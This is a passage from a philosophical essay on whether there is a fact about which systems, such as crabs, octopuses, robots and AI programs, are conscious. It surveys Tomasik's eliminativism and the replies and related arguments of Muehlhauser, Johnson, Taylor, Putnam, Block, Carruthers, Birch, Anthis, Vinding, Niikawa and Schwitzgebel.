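Tomasik then asked whether the friend's view was any less arbitrary. If physicists discovered a "pain particle" that was present whenever anyone suffered, why should we care about the particle? The friend might say that pain deserves concern because it isn't physical at all. But Tomasik doubted that anyone would care only about the feeling of putting your foot into silly putty if that turned out to be the only non-physical thing in the world.

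The putty example works well against the idea that pain matters because of the type of stuff it is, but a realist needn't hold that idea. They can say that pain matters because it hurts, and that anyone who has been burned knows why this is a reason to prevent it. When Tomasik calls pain a particle, he leaves out that it hurts, which on this view is the only thing about it that matters.

An eliminativist can give a partly similar answer. The processes in the fish's brain are driving the fish to try to end them, while the sand moving on a beach isn't trying to do anything. So someone who cares about the fish and not the sand has picked out a real difference, one that isn't up to us. This doesn't prove that the difference ought to matter to everyone, and Tomasik doesn't think anything could.

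The objection applies to the advice as well as the definition, since anyone who asks what to care about may want to know what would make an answer correct. It probably won't trouble people who think all moral views rest on attitudes. Those who believe in moral facts could still take the advice, but they would be asking which processes they *ought* to care about, and would think they could be wrong.

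### Electrons and sea slugs

Tomasik gives some weight to everything, because everything resembles a conscious mind at least slightly. In their conversation, Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses other concepts this way. The concept of furniture has fuzzy edges, but an electron isn't furniture even to a tiny degree. Someone who likes contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine doesn't have to like sea slugs a little, even though the two are a finite distance apart in a space of properties. Muehlhauser said that Tomasik's panpsychism was an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

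Tomasik agreed that ordinary speakers ignore such faint resemblances, but he thought they could matter to an agent trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide how much an electron counts as a table, because the universe contains roughly 10^80 electrons. For all of them together to matter less than the eight billion people now alive, each would have to matter less than about 10^-70 times as much as a person.

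This shows that tiny weights can have large consequences for those who assign them. It doesn't show that anyone has to assign them, since a table-maximiser could perfectly well give electrons a weight of zero. To see the difference, let *d* be the distance between some system and a typical conscious mind. Tomasik's weights behave roughly like 1/*d*, which shrinks forever without reaching zero. Muehlhauser's behave more like

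max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*)

which also falls gradually but is exactly zero for anything further away than *D*. Neither formula has a sudden drop, so a person can accept that consciousness is a matter of degree and still care about electrons not at all. The facts about electrons don't favour one formula over the other.

Eliminativists can also draw a hard line, as Tomasik says on Reducing Suffering, provided they accept that it will be arbitrary which systems fall just inside it. He comes close to drawing one when he says that the "infinity" program may have no value. He also told Muehlhauser that he disliked the thought of suffering in fundamental physics outweighing everything else, and that part of him would like to limit his concern to animals such as complex vertebrates. Open Philanthropy notes that his practical views might end up close to Muehlhauser's if he ignored every weight below some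 small amount. A colleague at the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik co-founded, had the impression that most researchers there also leaned towards eliminativism, but were more sceptical than he was about never drawing hard boundaries.

Muehlhauser's charge is therefore a good objection to how Tomasik measures resemblance. But neither Tomasik's definition of "conscious emotion" nor his advice depends on that measure.

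### Settling disagreements

In 2017 Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for a mathematical theory of experience, objected that views like Tomasik's leave people no way to settle disagreements about suffering. He pointed out that Tomasik and Yudkowsky have similar views about what minds are. Yet Tomasik thinks animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky is confident that they don't suffer at all, because they lack higher-order reasoning. If no definition of suffering is better than any other, Johnson argued, they can't resolve even easy cases such as dogs, let alone simulated brains or aliens.

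Johnson asked Tomasik what makes one definition of consciousness better than another. Tomasik said that a good one fits with our feelings of empathy, principles of non-discrimination and cognitive science, and he compared this to choosing a definition of justice. Johnson replied that people's views can only converge on the truth if there is a truth to converge on. That is right, but views can also converge for other reasons. Humans have similar brains, and as they learn more about animals they may come to care about the same things. Their agreement wouldn't prove them right, and it might reflect a shared bias, but it would be enough for them to act together.

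Johnson also had a more technical worry about how to decide what a physical system is computing. Suppose someone shakes a bag of popcorn and the kernels move into new positions. Depending on the code used to translate those positions into the states of a computer, someone could say that the bag had just simulated a person being tortured, or that it had done nothing of the kind. Johnson saw no principled way to choose between the codes, and thought that people could therefore "prove" that any physical system was better or worse than any other.

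The AI researcher Jessica Taylor replied that a vague standard can still rule out absurd answers. She compared it to the universal prior, a mathematical method of prediction that favours patterns a short computer program could produce. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and nobody has shown that one language is the right one. With a strange enough language, the method predicts that a one will probably follow nine zeros. People don't conclude from this that all predictions are equally good, because they can see that the language is weird, even if they struggle to say exactly why. Taylor thought a code under which popcorn simulates a cat would look weird in the same way.

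Taylor also suggested a possible rule, that a physical system runs a program only if it would have behaved differently had the program's values been different. Popcorn would fail this test, because the kernels would have landed in the same places whatever the imaginary cat was doing. She didn't insist that the rule was correct, and said that stating it exactly would require a theory of such "what if" claims, which nobody has yet. If no simple rule worked, she would accept that people's judgments about these cases are complicated and can only be improved gradually.

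Taylor's reply deals well with popcorn, but it is less useful for the crab, where neither Ruth's answer nor Owen's looks absurd. Johnson is right that an eliminativist can't promise them a way to agree, but a fact about whether the crab is conscious wouldn't be enough either. If property dualism were true, there would be such a fact, and Ruth and Owen, who know everything about the crab's body, would still be arguing. They would need a fact they could measure, which Johnson's institute hopes to find. Even then, Tomasik would ask whether the property they measured was the one he cared about. He already asks this about Phi, a formula that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness. Almost any system has some Phi, and Tomasik suspects he values a more specific set of things that brains do during emotional experiences.

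Johnson's last worry, about power, was that people who believed both that suffering must be eliminated at all costs and that each person defines suffering for themselves could justify anything. He added that Tomasik's group had always been thoughtful and cooperative, but a less scrupulous person could define suffering to exclude their victims' pain. If Owen did this to the crab because he likes crab meat, Ruth could point out that he would be horrified to see the same processes in his dog. If he answered that he didn't mind being inconsistent, she would have no further fact about the crab to show him. A realist could at least tell him that he was wrong, though that probably wouldn't stop him from cooking the crab.

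## Arguments that there may be no fact about which systems are conscious

A person can be certain that their own burns hurt and still think that the question of whether a crab is conscious has no answer. There might be a fact about whether a person is conscious but none about whether a crab is, just as there is a fact about what time it is in Paris but none about what time it is on the Sun, because nobody has set a time zone for the Sun. This would be a case of indeterminacy, in which no fact makes one answer to a question right and the other wrong. Hilary Putnam and Peter Carruthers argued for indeterminacy without denying that people have experiences, and Jonathan Birch argues that a popular kind of materialism leads to it. Jacy Reese Anthis, by contrast, argues from indeterminacy to eliminativism.

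### A robot called Oscar

In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar who has the same psychology as a person. Oscar obeys the same psychological laws as people, so his inner states affect one another and his behavior just as beliefs and pains do in people. Having the same psychology is different from behaving the same way, since two people can obey the same laws and behave very differently, even if they had similar childhoods. But Oscar is made of different materials. When he looks at a rose, an electronic switch turns on where a person's neurons would fire, and he says that the rose looks red. Is he really seeing red, and is he conscious at all?

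Putnam thought that robots might one day demand civil rights, perhaps much sooner than his readers expected. He considered arguments for and against robots being conscious and found none that worked. One argument against was that a robot only plays back its programmer's ideas, as a record player plays back music. Putnam replied that Oscar, the robot he imagined, can learn. If Oscar grows up among people and makes up a joke, his programmer may never have thought of it. Another argument was that Oscar has no character of his own, because someone could reprogram him. But Oscar has a human psychology, so a programmer could change him only as much as a brain surgeon could, in principle, change a person. Both arguments rely on the fact that somebody designed Oscar. By the same reasoning, if people discovered that they had been designed too, they would have to conclude that they had never been conscious.

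The philosopher Paul Ziff had suggested to Putnam that Oscar can't be conscious because he isn't alive. Someone who took apart a flower and found gears inside would call it a mechanism, even if it grew well. Putnam asked what Ziff would say about two robots built to the same plan, one of metal and the other of a soft material like living tissue. Ziff would apparently have to call the soft one alive and the metal one a machine, and Putnam didn't think the meaning of "alive" required that.

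Putnam also rejected the arguments that Oscar is conscious. Some materialists said that the sensation of red is a brain process. If it is the process that occurs in people, Oscar doesn't have the sensation, but if it is either that process or the corresponding one in Oscar, he does. Putnam found no basis in the materialists' theory for choosing between these. Others said that words like "pain" get their meaning from a theory of how people behave, and that this theory fits Oscar equally well. Putnam objected that such a theory could turn out to be false, so a man with a burned hand would have to say that he thinks he is in pain but can't be sure until psychologists have checked the theory.

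The remaining view was that Oscar either is or isn't conscious, but nobody can tell which. This seems natural because people can imagine being Oscar, looking down and seeing metal feet. Putnam replied that a sentence can make sense without being true or false. His example was "The present King of France is bald", which people understand even though France has no king.

He then imagined that robots like Oscar build machines of their own, which they regard as mere ROBOTS. A robot philosopher might wonder whether ROBOTS have sensations, find both answers easy to imagine, and conclude that no robot will ever know. Putnam thought this philosopher would clearly be confused. The robot already knows everything about how the ROBOT works and can answer any reasonable question about it. Putnam said people are in exactly the same position with Oscar, and that the question whether robots are conscious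 "calls for a decision and not for a discovery".

Putnam described a decision about whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we do, we can find out whether a robot, Oscar, is in pain the same way we would with a neighbour. If we don't, nothing counts as Oscar's being in pain. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false.

Putnam's conclusion depends heavily on the example of the ROBOTS, which will persuade only some readers. If robots do feel things, then a robot who asks whether ROBOTS feel things is asking a sensible question, and might have no way to answer it. So someone who is unsure whether Oscar feels things should also be unsure whether the robot philosopher is confused. Putnam admitted that robots might have undetectable properties, but said that no one had given any reason to think so. His argument assumes that anyone who believes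 in a further property must provide one. It doesn't assume eliminativism. Putnam found it absurd that pain might turn out not to exist, and he didn't think that psychological properties were physical ones.

The philosopher Rogers Albritton replied in *Mere Robots and Others*, a comment the journal printed after Putnam's paper. He thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote", and doubted that the idea of a robot with a human psychology was as clear as Putnam assumed. But he had some sympathy with Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, and not an opinion that the person has one. If a robot talked to us all day, Albritton said, we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us. In that case people would find that they had started treating Oscar as a person without having decided anything about him.

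Putnam's decision also fits a talking robot much better than a crab. Crabs and dogs will never join a linguistic community, so this can't be how people decide about animals. Tomasik's version, deciding which systems to care about, at least covers crabs.

### Commander Data

Block has defended a view close to the one Putnam dismissed, that there is a fact about whether the robot is conscious but nobody can discover it. His example in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002) is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* who is the subject of a trial over whether a scientist may take him apart. In Block's version, Data matches people in everything that we know about the mind from common sense. For instance, injuring him puts him in a state that makes him moan. But his brain works on quite different principles, and may differ from a human one in ways that only a psychologist would notice.

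Block thinks that this match gives us some reason to believe Data is conscious, but that further discoveries could cancel it. Suppose the state that makes Data moan were physically the same as the one that regulates a person's pituitary gland. People don't feel that regulation, so we would have reason to doubt that Data felt his state either. Block therefore stipulates that Data's brain has no such overlap with the unconscious parts of ours. We would then have no good grounds for believing that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and we can't even describe what such grounds would be like. Block calls this the "harder problem".

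The problem arises because scientists have to start from human beings. In people, for example, perceived brightness rises with the energy of the light according to a mathematical rule called a power law. If Data's responses to light followed a different rule, this might mean that he doesn't experience brightness, or only that human nerves follow the power law and his circuits don't. To find out which, scientists would first need to know whether he is conscious. Octopuses raise a similar problem, with the complication that both their psychology and their bodies differ from ours. Block doesn't rule out that someone will find a way forward.

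In comments on an earlier version of the paper, the philosophers Hartry Field and David Papineau suggested that people would just have to decide whether to call Data conscious. Explorers who found a material on another planet that was like wood in some ways but not in others would likewise have to decide whether to call it wood. Block replied that a decision could settle the question for wood but not for consciousness. Chemists can make water with a heavier form of hydrogen, and people can settle whether it is really water by choosing a wide or a narrow definition. But if people chose a narrow definition of "conscious" that excluded Data, they could still ask whether his state feels the same as theirs.

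Block accepts that there may be borderline cases of consciousness, perhaps including fish, but he denies that our inability to find out whether Data is conscious shows that Data is one of them. He points out that Data could tell the court that he doesn't know how to find out whether its members are conscious.

Field and Papineau could answer that "feels the same" is as unsettled as "conscious", so rephrasing the question that way doesn't show that it has an answer. Block's reply works only if "feel" already refers to one thing, which Data must either have or lack. Carruthers and Birch give reasons to doubt that it does.

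### What "this" refers to

Carruthers thinks people get their idea of experience by attending to their own and thinking of it as *this* sort of thing. In The Brains Blog's *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he compares this to visiting a new city and exclaiming, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!" The visitor may not be able to say what she likes about it, she isn't relying on a definition, and no expert can correct her. Carruthers thinks another neighbourhood would be the same sort if someone who judged neighbourhoods exactly as she does would say so on seeing it.

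Ruth's question about the crab should then work similarly. The crab has a state of *this* sort if it would say that it had one, supposing it judged its own states as Ruth judges hers. But to make such a judgment, a crab would need to be able to think about its own perceptions. Its mind would then be quite unlike a crab's, and we would learn nothing from its answer about the crab in Ruth's bucket. Carruthers, whose own example is a monkey, concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

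Simon, in a review of Carruthers's *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), uses a goldfish to illustrate the difficulty. To judge its own states as a person does, the goldfish would need something like a human mind. Any goldfish with a human mind would correctly report that it was conscious, so every goldfish would pass this test, whatever its brain was like. There would also be many equally good ways to imagine a goldfish with such a mind. In some, it could think about a particular state of its brain, and in others it couldn't, so the test gives no single answer about that state.

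A reader of the blog asked whether the monkey might lack only the *concept* of consciousness and not consciousness itself. Carruthers replied that the concept is first-personal, and that the imagined judgment is what makes it true or false that another creature has such states. This isn't obvious. A snowflake placed on a hot metal scale would melt before anyone could read its weight, but it would still have had a weight. Likewise, Carruthers's test may change the monkey's mind too much to be useful, but there could still be a fact about what the monkey was feeling.

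His answer has to be that the two cases differ because whether something is of *this* sort depends only on how people like us would judge it. He writes that if the word picked out a special felt quality, it would be clear what it took for a monkey to have it, but that there are no such qualities. He still thinks that adults have experiences, but on his view an experience is an ordinary brain state that people can also think about in a special, first-person way. His argument therefore assumes a modest materialism, and a realist who believes in special felt qualities has no reason to accept the argument.

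Carruthers has a second argument, which doesn't use the imagined test. He accepts global workspace theory for people, and some animals have brains that broadcast information in a partly similar way. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* points out that animal minds resemble ours in many respects, and that different animals come closer in different ones. When Ruth thinks of her pain as *this*, her thought doesn't determine how similar a crab's system would have to be, or in which respects. Carruthers also can't say that the crab is conscious to some degree, because he thinks phenomenal consciousness doesn't come in degrees.

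Simon replies that a word can refer to something definite even if the way people use it doesn't settle what that is. One theory, reference magnetism, holds that words tend to refer to the natural category that best fits how people use them. Carruthers himself describes a plausible candidate, the category of systems that give a mind a "centre" around which its parts can coordinate. If "conscious" refers to that category, many animals are conscious. We might not know which category the word refers to, but that would be ignorance of the kind Block describes rather than indeterminacy.

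Other critics reject Carruthers's conclusion. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls it nihilism and traces it to combining global workspace theory with an account of how people think about their own experiences. Black (2020) argues that comparing the science of consciousness with other research into the unobservable basis of natural phenomena gives us a way to reject Carruthers's argument. In his own reply, *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020), Birch thought it unlikely that science would ever lead us to accept that there are no facts about consciousness to discover beyond healthy adult humans. Two years later, he described a problem that might lead materialists to accept something similar.

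### Two properties and one word

In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) asks what "phenomenal consciousness" refers to if type-B materialists are right. On their view, people have many false beliefs about consciousness, such as that it is impossible to explain physically, so those beliefs can't determine which physical property the word refers to. Experts can't determine it either, as doctors do for "arthritis", because textbooks on consciousness define it by pointing readers to their own experience. The reference must then depend on how people sort their own states. For example, a woman looking at a blue sky says she is conscious of the sky but not of digesting her breakfast. The word refers to whatever physical property is shared by all the states she sorts as conscious.

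Birch, following Papineau, argues that conscious states probably share at least two properties. One is a functional property, F, perhaps entering a global workspace, and the other, N, is the activity of the neurons that do this job in humans. Whenever someone is conscious of the sky, their brain has both. But N probably depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have, while birds, fish and octopuses may have evolved F with different neurons. Some robots might have F too. Someone who sorts her own states into conscious and unconscious can't show whether she is talking about F or N, because she never has one without the other. Putnam had the same difficulty choosing between "P1" and "P1 or P2". Block thinks one answer is right but we can't find out which, while Papineau thinks nothing makes either answer right.

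So the crab may have F but lack N, in which case nothing would make either Ruth's or Owen's answer right.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested a way to choose between F and N. Suppose someone often says of a place, "It's that sort of neighbourhood, so they'll soon pick up the litter," and is usually right. These neighbourhoods may be both prosperous and free of guns, but if only their prosperity explains why people pick up the litter, "that sort" refers to prosperous neighbourhoods. People also make good predictions about consciousness, for example that someone will probably remember what they consciously saw. Could these predictions show whether the word "consciousness" refers to F or N?

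Birch doubts it. Psychologists can explain the memories by how F connects to the system for storing them, and neuroscientists can explain them by how the neurons in N connect to other neurons. Both explanations work. Predictions about creatures that have F without N might help us choose between them, but we couldn't check a prediction about what an octopus consciously saw without already knowing whether octopuses are conscious.

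This indeterminacy goes well beyond ordinary vagueness. The neocortex evolved gradually, so some ancestor of today's mammals probably had a borderline neocortex. Birch calls that kind of indeterminacy mild because it affects few living species, if any. The choice between F and N, however, affects every bird and fish that has F.

Simon's answer to Carruthers may help here, since either F or N might be the more natural category. But both look like respectable scientific categories, since F covers many creatures that process information in similar ways and N covers a group with closely related brains. Someone who thinks the word refers to one of them still has to explain what makes that one more natural. Dualists avoid the problem more easily, because if there is a special property of hurting, as Ruth's intuitions suggest, the word can refer to that. Birch has therefore given type-B materialists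 a strong reason to think that the question about the crab has no answer, though he hasn't shown that it has none.

### Definitions too loose for the question

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, gives an argument that depends less on any theory of the mind. People define consciousness with imprecise phrases such as "what it is like to be" something, but a question such as "Is this computer program conscious?" seems to require a precise answer. Suppose engineers built a sophisticated AI system and understood every detail of how it worked. Anthis asks what they would then check for, since the definitions don't specify what would make the system conscious.

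Anthis illustrates this with an invented word. Someone draws some shapes, points to one, and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody else can now sort the remaining shapes into baltads and non-baltads. They could try to guess the speaker's rule, but no guess would be correct if the speaker has no rule in mind.

Anthis turns this into an argument for eliminativism by adding a definition of existence. On this definition, a property exists only if someone with unlimited knowledge and power could say, for all or nearly all things, whether and to what extent they have it. Nobody could do this for consciousness as people now define it, so Anthis concludes that consciousness doesn't exist. On this view, it also makes no sense to say that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious.

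Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness don't exist in this sense either. That causes no trouble, because nobody tries to discover whether a raincoat is really wet. Similarly, biologists can study how viruses work without knowing whether viruses are "really" alive. Anthis admits that readers who dislike this definition of existence can take the paper to be asking whether consciousness is vaguer than people claim.

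Anthis's claim about definitions is harder to defend. A loosely defined word can still refer to something exact. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could describe gold only as a heavy yellow metal, but many philosophers would say there was already a fact about whether a given lump was gold. Putnam famously held a similar view about water. Anthis says people could discover whether a lump was gold only after they had decided exactly what gold was.

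Even if Anthis is wrong about gold, the comparison helps Ruth only if "conscious" refers to one thing in her brain, as "gold" refers to one element. Birch's argument suggests that there are at least two. Anthis describes what it would take to find just one. Neuroscientists would have to discover a circuit that all conscious adults share. When they switched it off, people would say that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. When engineers copied the circuit into an AI system, the system would start to report experiences. Anthis says the vagueness wouldn't matter much in practice if this happened, but thinks it extremely unlikely.

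### Whether people are clear cases

For Putnam, people already treat one another as members of one linguistic community, so Ruth can find out whether Owen is in pain by asking him or watching him limp. Carruthers also counts Owen as a clear case, because Owen can already think about his own states and Ruth doesn't have to imagine his mind being altered to apply Carruthers's test.

A newborn baby can't do this, and Carruthers accepts that there is no fact about whether babies are phenomenally conscious. He says the same about people with severe cognitive disabilities. Many readers will think this counts against his argument, since they are surer that a crying baby feels something than they are of any theory about the word "this". Simon also sees a tension between Carruthers's view of babies and one of the book's tests for a theory of consciousness, which is whether it makes every human mental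 state definitely conscious or definitely not. Simon suggests limiting the test to beings that are definitely conscious, which would leave babies out.

Birch's argument doesn't raise the same doubt about babies. He allows that all mammals may share N. If they also have F, they are conscious whichever property the word "consciousness" refers to. A baby and a mouse could then both be clear cases of consciousness, while a crow, which may have F but not N, would not be.

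Anthis allows for the fewest clear cases. Anthis doesn't deny that Ruth can point to her own experience and say that it exists, but holds that this doesn't settle whether anyone else is conscious, even another human, until people agree on a better definition. This seems too strong. Philosophers who study vagueness often count a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. Owen's brain is so much like Ruth's that any reasonable definition that counts her as conscious will count him too. But some reasonable definitions might well include the crab while others exclude it, so this argument doesn't show that the question Ruth started with has an answer.

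### Whether ethics inherits the indeterminacy

Birch thinks that if a creature consciously experiences things as good or bad for it, its interests should take priority over those of a similar creature that doesn't. He describes how the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the injured spot until they received a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they were injected and to prefer the one where they were given the anaesthetic. This is good evidence that octopuses register injury as bad. But if there is no fact about whether they consciously experience it as bad, there is also no fact about whether their interests should take priority. Birch thinks that type-B materialists must accept this conclusion about many animals unless they give up the link between consciousness and moral priority.

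*Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* (2018), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a similar problem for crustaceans. Some theories of consciousness require a creature to have thoughts about its own states and others don't. If these theories fit our idea of consciousness equally well, there may be no fact about whether a crab's pain-like states are conscious, or about whether we have any reason to prevent them. The speaker considers giving such a state partial weight:

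disvalue = *d* × *v*

Here *d* is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the state counts as conscious, and *v* is how bad it would be if it were clearly conscious. If *d* is 0.5 for a crab's state and *v* is 10, the state has a disvalue of 5. Unlike a probability, *d* doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. The speaker doubts that anyone can say exactly how far a state is from being fully conscious, or how bad it would be if it were. But without some such scale, it would be equally arbitrary to treat the crab's state just like a human pain or to ignore it.

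Carruthers denies that this problem has to carry over to ethics. On OUPblog, he distinguishes empathy, which involves imagining what a creature's experience is like, from sympathy for what it wants and suffers, which one can understand from the outside. He suggests that sympathy may be all we need to raise ethical questions about animals. Owen can see that the crab is trying to get out of the pot and wish it well without asking what the water feels like. But according to Simon, the book argues only that reasonable moral theories can do without consciousness, and does not rule out a hedonistic utilitarianism that counts only felt pleasure and pain. Someone who holds that theory would have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad. Simon wonders why Carruthers doesn't go further and tell moral philosophers, as well as scientists, to stop asking about consciousness.

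Carruthers also thinks the question of animal consciousness doesn't matter to science, and he held a similar view before he believed in indeterminacy. *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (2005) argued from a different theory that few animals are likely to be phenomenally conscious. But this might be only a trivial difference between their minds and ours, he argued, because phenomenal consciousness may do very little in human thinking. He now thinks there is no fact of the matter, but his advice to psychologists is still that they can go on comparing how well different animals plan and remember.

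Anthis proposes that people ask directly which features of a mind they care about, so that ethical decisions don't depend on the word "conscious". Anthis expects people who do this to give more weight to insects and simple AI systems. Someone who believes consciousness is a hidden property may treat an insect's odd appearance or evolutionary distance from us as evidence that the insect lacks it. If there is no hidden property, those differences matter only if people care about them for their own sake, and few do. Anthis describes this shift toward insects and simple AI systems as a tendency and gives no data for it. Eliminativists could instead decide to care only about features that insects lack.

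### How free the choice is

Even if the facts don't settle whether a creature is conscious, there may be moral reasons to call it conscious. Putnam thought that the English language left people free to call the robot Oscar conscious or not. He preferred to extend the concept to robots, because discriminating against someone for having hard body parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. People who accept this comparison aren't morally free to leave Oscar out. But Block, who suspects that consciousness depends on biology, would say that, unlike skin colour, what Oscar is made of might determine whether he feels anything.

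Carruthers (2018) sees little point in choosing which systems to call conscious. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, he supposes that we know everything about how a salmon or a honeybee works, and asks what we would add by calling it conscious. He answers that we would only be putting it in a category we have made up. Anthis thinks the choice could be useful, but calls it relatively arbitrary. Astronomers once applied "star" to any small, bright object in the sky and later restricted it to balls of plasma, which made the word more useful without answering an old question about which lights were really stars. Anthis breaks consciousness down into five characteristics, including reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment) and mood-like states, and doesn't claim that others must use the same list.

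Birch looks for rules for how to act when there is no fact to guide people. The most permissive rule, which comes from work by the philosopher Robert Williams, allows Owen to treat an animal whose consciousness is indeterminate as conscious or not, provided he is consistent afterwards. If he decides that crows don't count because they lack N, he must treat octopuses and robots that lack N the same way. A single arbitrary decision would then settle how he treats most animals on Earth.

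A more cautious rule is to treat every animal whose consciousness is indeterminate as conscious whenever it might suffer. Suppose Ruth can save either a definitely conscious mouse or an indeterminate crab from the same injury. Under this rule she has no reason to prefer the mouse, although most people would say she has some. If she instead always put definitely conscious animals first, she would have to save one mouse before any number of crabs. She could also count the mouse as worth five crabs, but the facts give her no reason to choose five rather than fifty.

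Birch raises another problem for any rule that lets people favour animals with brains like theirs. He imagines that birds evolve to be as thoughtful as humans and come up with their own word for experience. It is indeterminate whether that word refers to F or to the bird neurons that produce it. Under the permissive rule, a bird could decide that only creatures with bird neurons count, and treat people as if they felt nothing. If Ruth can put the mouse first because it shares her kind of neurons, the bird can put a sparrow before Ruth. Someone could accept this and say every species may favour its own kind of brain. But anyone who thinks the bird would be wronging Ruth can't use the same rule to put the mouse before the crab.

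Birch thinks these consequences are a reason to hope that type-B materialism is false, but he says that treating them as evidence against it would be wishful thinking. He allows that the other views may have problems that are just as bad.

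## The objection that experience is a fact whatever we decide

Birch's rules are for people who have no fact about the crab to rely on. Realists think there is a fact, and that no rule or decision can change it. Vinding (2016), in *Consciousness Realism*, argues that if someone is being tortured, nothing an onlooker says or thinks changes what it is like for them. He compares experience to physical pressure, which doesn't depend on observers either.

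Vinding, a friend of Tomasik's, wrote the essay partly in reply to him. He thinks pain is a complex physical state, which evolution made use of because it drives animals away from harm, so he isn't a dualist. But he objects to Tomasik's appeal to simplicity. Tomasik treats qualia as an extra that a tidy theory can do without, whereas Vinding says pain is one of the things a theory has to explain. Otherwise, he argues, we could also simplify our picture of the world by denying gravity or protein folding. Tomasik would answer, as he did in the argument from belief, that only Ruth's belief that she hurts needs explaining.

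The blog Nintil argues for realism more bluntly. Its author would sooner give up relativity and neuroscience than the belief that consciousness is real, and points out that calling a spoon a fork doesn't make it one. An eliminativist can agree about the spoon and still think that calling the crab conscious is more like calling the rock on the beach a table, which people could choose to do or not.

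### A village that decides not to care

Suppose a fishing village votes that crabs don't matter and starts boiling them alive. If "is it conscious?" means "should we care about it?", the villagers have also decided whether crabs are conscious. A critic can call them cruel, or inconsistent because they are kind to their dogs. If Vinding is right that experience is a fact whatever we decide, the critic can also tell them that they may be wrong about whether crabs are conscious.

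This last charge doesn't apply to a villager who admits that the crab is in agony but doesn't care. Another villager might be kind and boil the crab only because she is sure, wrongly, that it feels nothing. She would be horrified to learn that it felt anything. The village could also make the opposite mistake by giving up crab soup for the crabs' sake when crabs feel nothing, which would benefit no one.

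Vinding overstates how much eliminativists have to give up here. He says that on their view people can believe anything about consciousness without risk of being wrong, even that what you call suffering is really happiness. But Tomasik thinks that once the villagers have said which processes they care about, they can be wrong about whether crabs have them. If they called the crab in the pot happy, they would also have to explain why it was trying to get out. Only a realist can say that the villagers might know everything about the crab's nerves, apply their own standards correctly, and still be wrong about whether the crab is in pain.

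For this to be true, "conscious" has to refer to something definite that the villagers didn't choose. Realists have tried to identify that thing by pointing to their own experience, giving examples, and proposing an experiment.

### Pointing inward

Mannino said that by "pain" he means *this*, and Tomasik answered that minds, unlike electrons, differ from one another. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik goes further, saying that if "this thing I'm feeling" were the whole definition of consciousness, a mind even slightly different from the speaker's would not be conscious.

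That is too strong, because people can learn a word for a kind of thing by pointing at examples, even when the examples differ. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes a visitor to an Australian park whose friend points at an animal and says its kind is called a koala. The visitor can then use the word for other koalas, though no two are exactly alike. He could also point at the animal without the friend's help and decide to call its kind a "hug devil". Niikawa thinks people can name a kind of headache in much the same way.

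Niikawa describes two possible ways to determine which animals the name "hug devil" covers. It may depend partly on the animal's biology, in which case the visitor could mistake a distant wombat for a hug devil and a zoologist could correct him. Or it may depend on which animals he can recognise. Niikawa doesn't choose between them, but the choice matters for the crab. If experiences fall into kinds as animals do, the crab's state either is or isn't the same kind as Ruth's burn, whatever she decides. If the classification depends only on what Ruth can recognise, she has a problem, because she can't inspect the crab's state from the inside.

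The biological answer doesn't fully answer Tomasik's objection. The animal in the park is a koala, but it is also a marsupial and a mammal, and pointing at it doesn't show which of these "hug devil" means. Birch found the same difficulty with F and N. Tomasik also quotes the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who asks whether a fly, a mouse and a person who are all aware of a moving object are in the same state. Sloman thinks the question has no answer, because what feels like one simple thing has many parts, and another creature may have only some of them. If the same is true of pain, the crab might have only part of what Ruth is pointing at. That would be a fact about the crab, but the villagers couldn't use it to decide whether to say yes or no.

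Pointing to an experience works much better for the person having it than for anyone else. Mannino asked what would follow if someone discovered that his own skull was empty, and thought Tomasik would have to say that Mannino wasn't conscious. Tomasik replied that he would still call Mannino conscious, though in a different way, because Mannino would still talk and act the same. Tomasik was classifying Mannino by his behavior, but Mannino wouldn't need to listen to himself talk to find out whether his head ached. Tomasik's reply therefore shows only that Mannino's "this" leaves open which other creatures the word applies to, not that it refers to nothing.

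### A definition by examples

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel replied to Frankish by trying to define phenomenal consciousness without assuming anything a cautious materialist would reject. As Schwitzgebel read him, Frankish thought that realists either build doubtful claims into their definition, such as that experience isn't physical, or end up with something so modest that it is no longer what they meant.

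Schwitzgebel gives two lists. The first includes the colours people see when they press their palms against their closed eyes, the tune of "Happy Birthday" sung in the head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. The second includes the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut, the release of growth hormone, and a picture shown for a few milliseconds before something else covers it. He says phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the things on the first list have and those on the second lack. He compares this to teaching someone the word "pink" with examples such as shirts and cherry blossom, since the learner doesn't need a theory of colour first.

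He doesn't claim that experience is private, indescribable or beyond physics, and he suspects that it generally isn't. But he wants the definition to leave people room to wonder. Someone can wonder whether the curve *y* = *x*² − 2*x* + 2 ever crosses the *x* axis, although the equation already settles that it doesn't. Similarly, someone can wonder whether snails are conscious, even if the answer turns out to follow from facts about their nerves.

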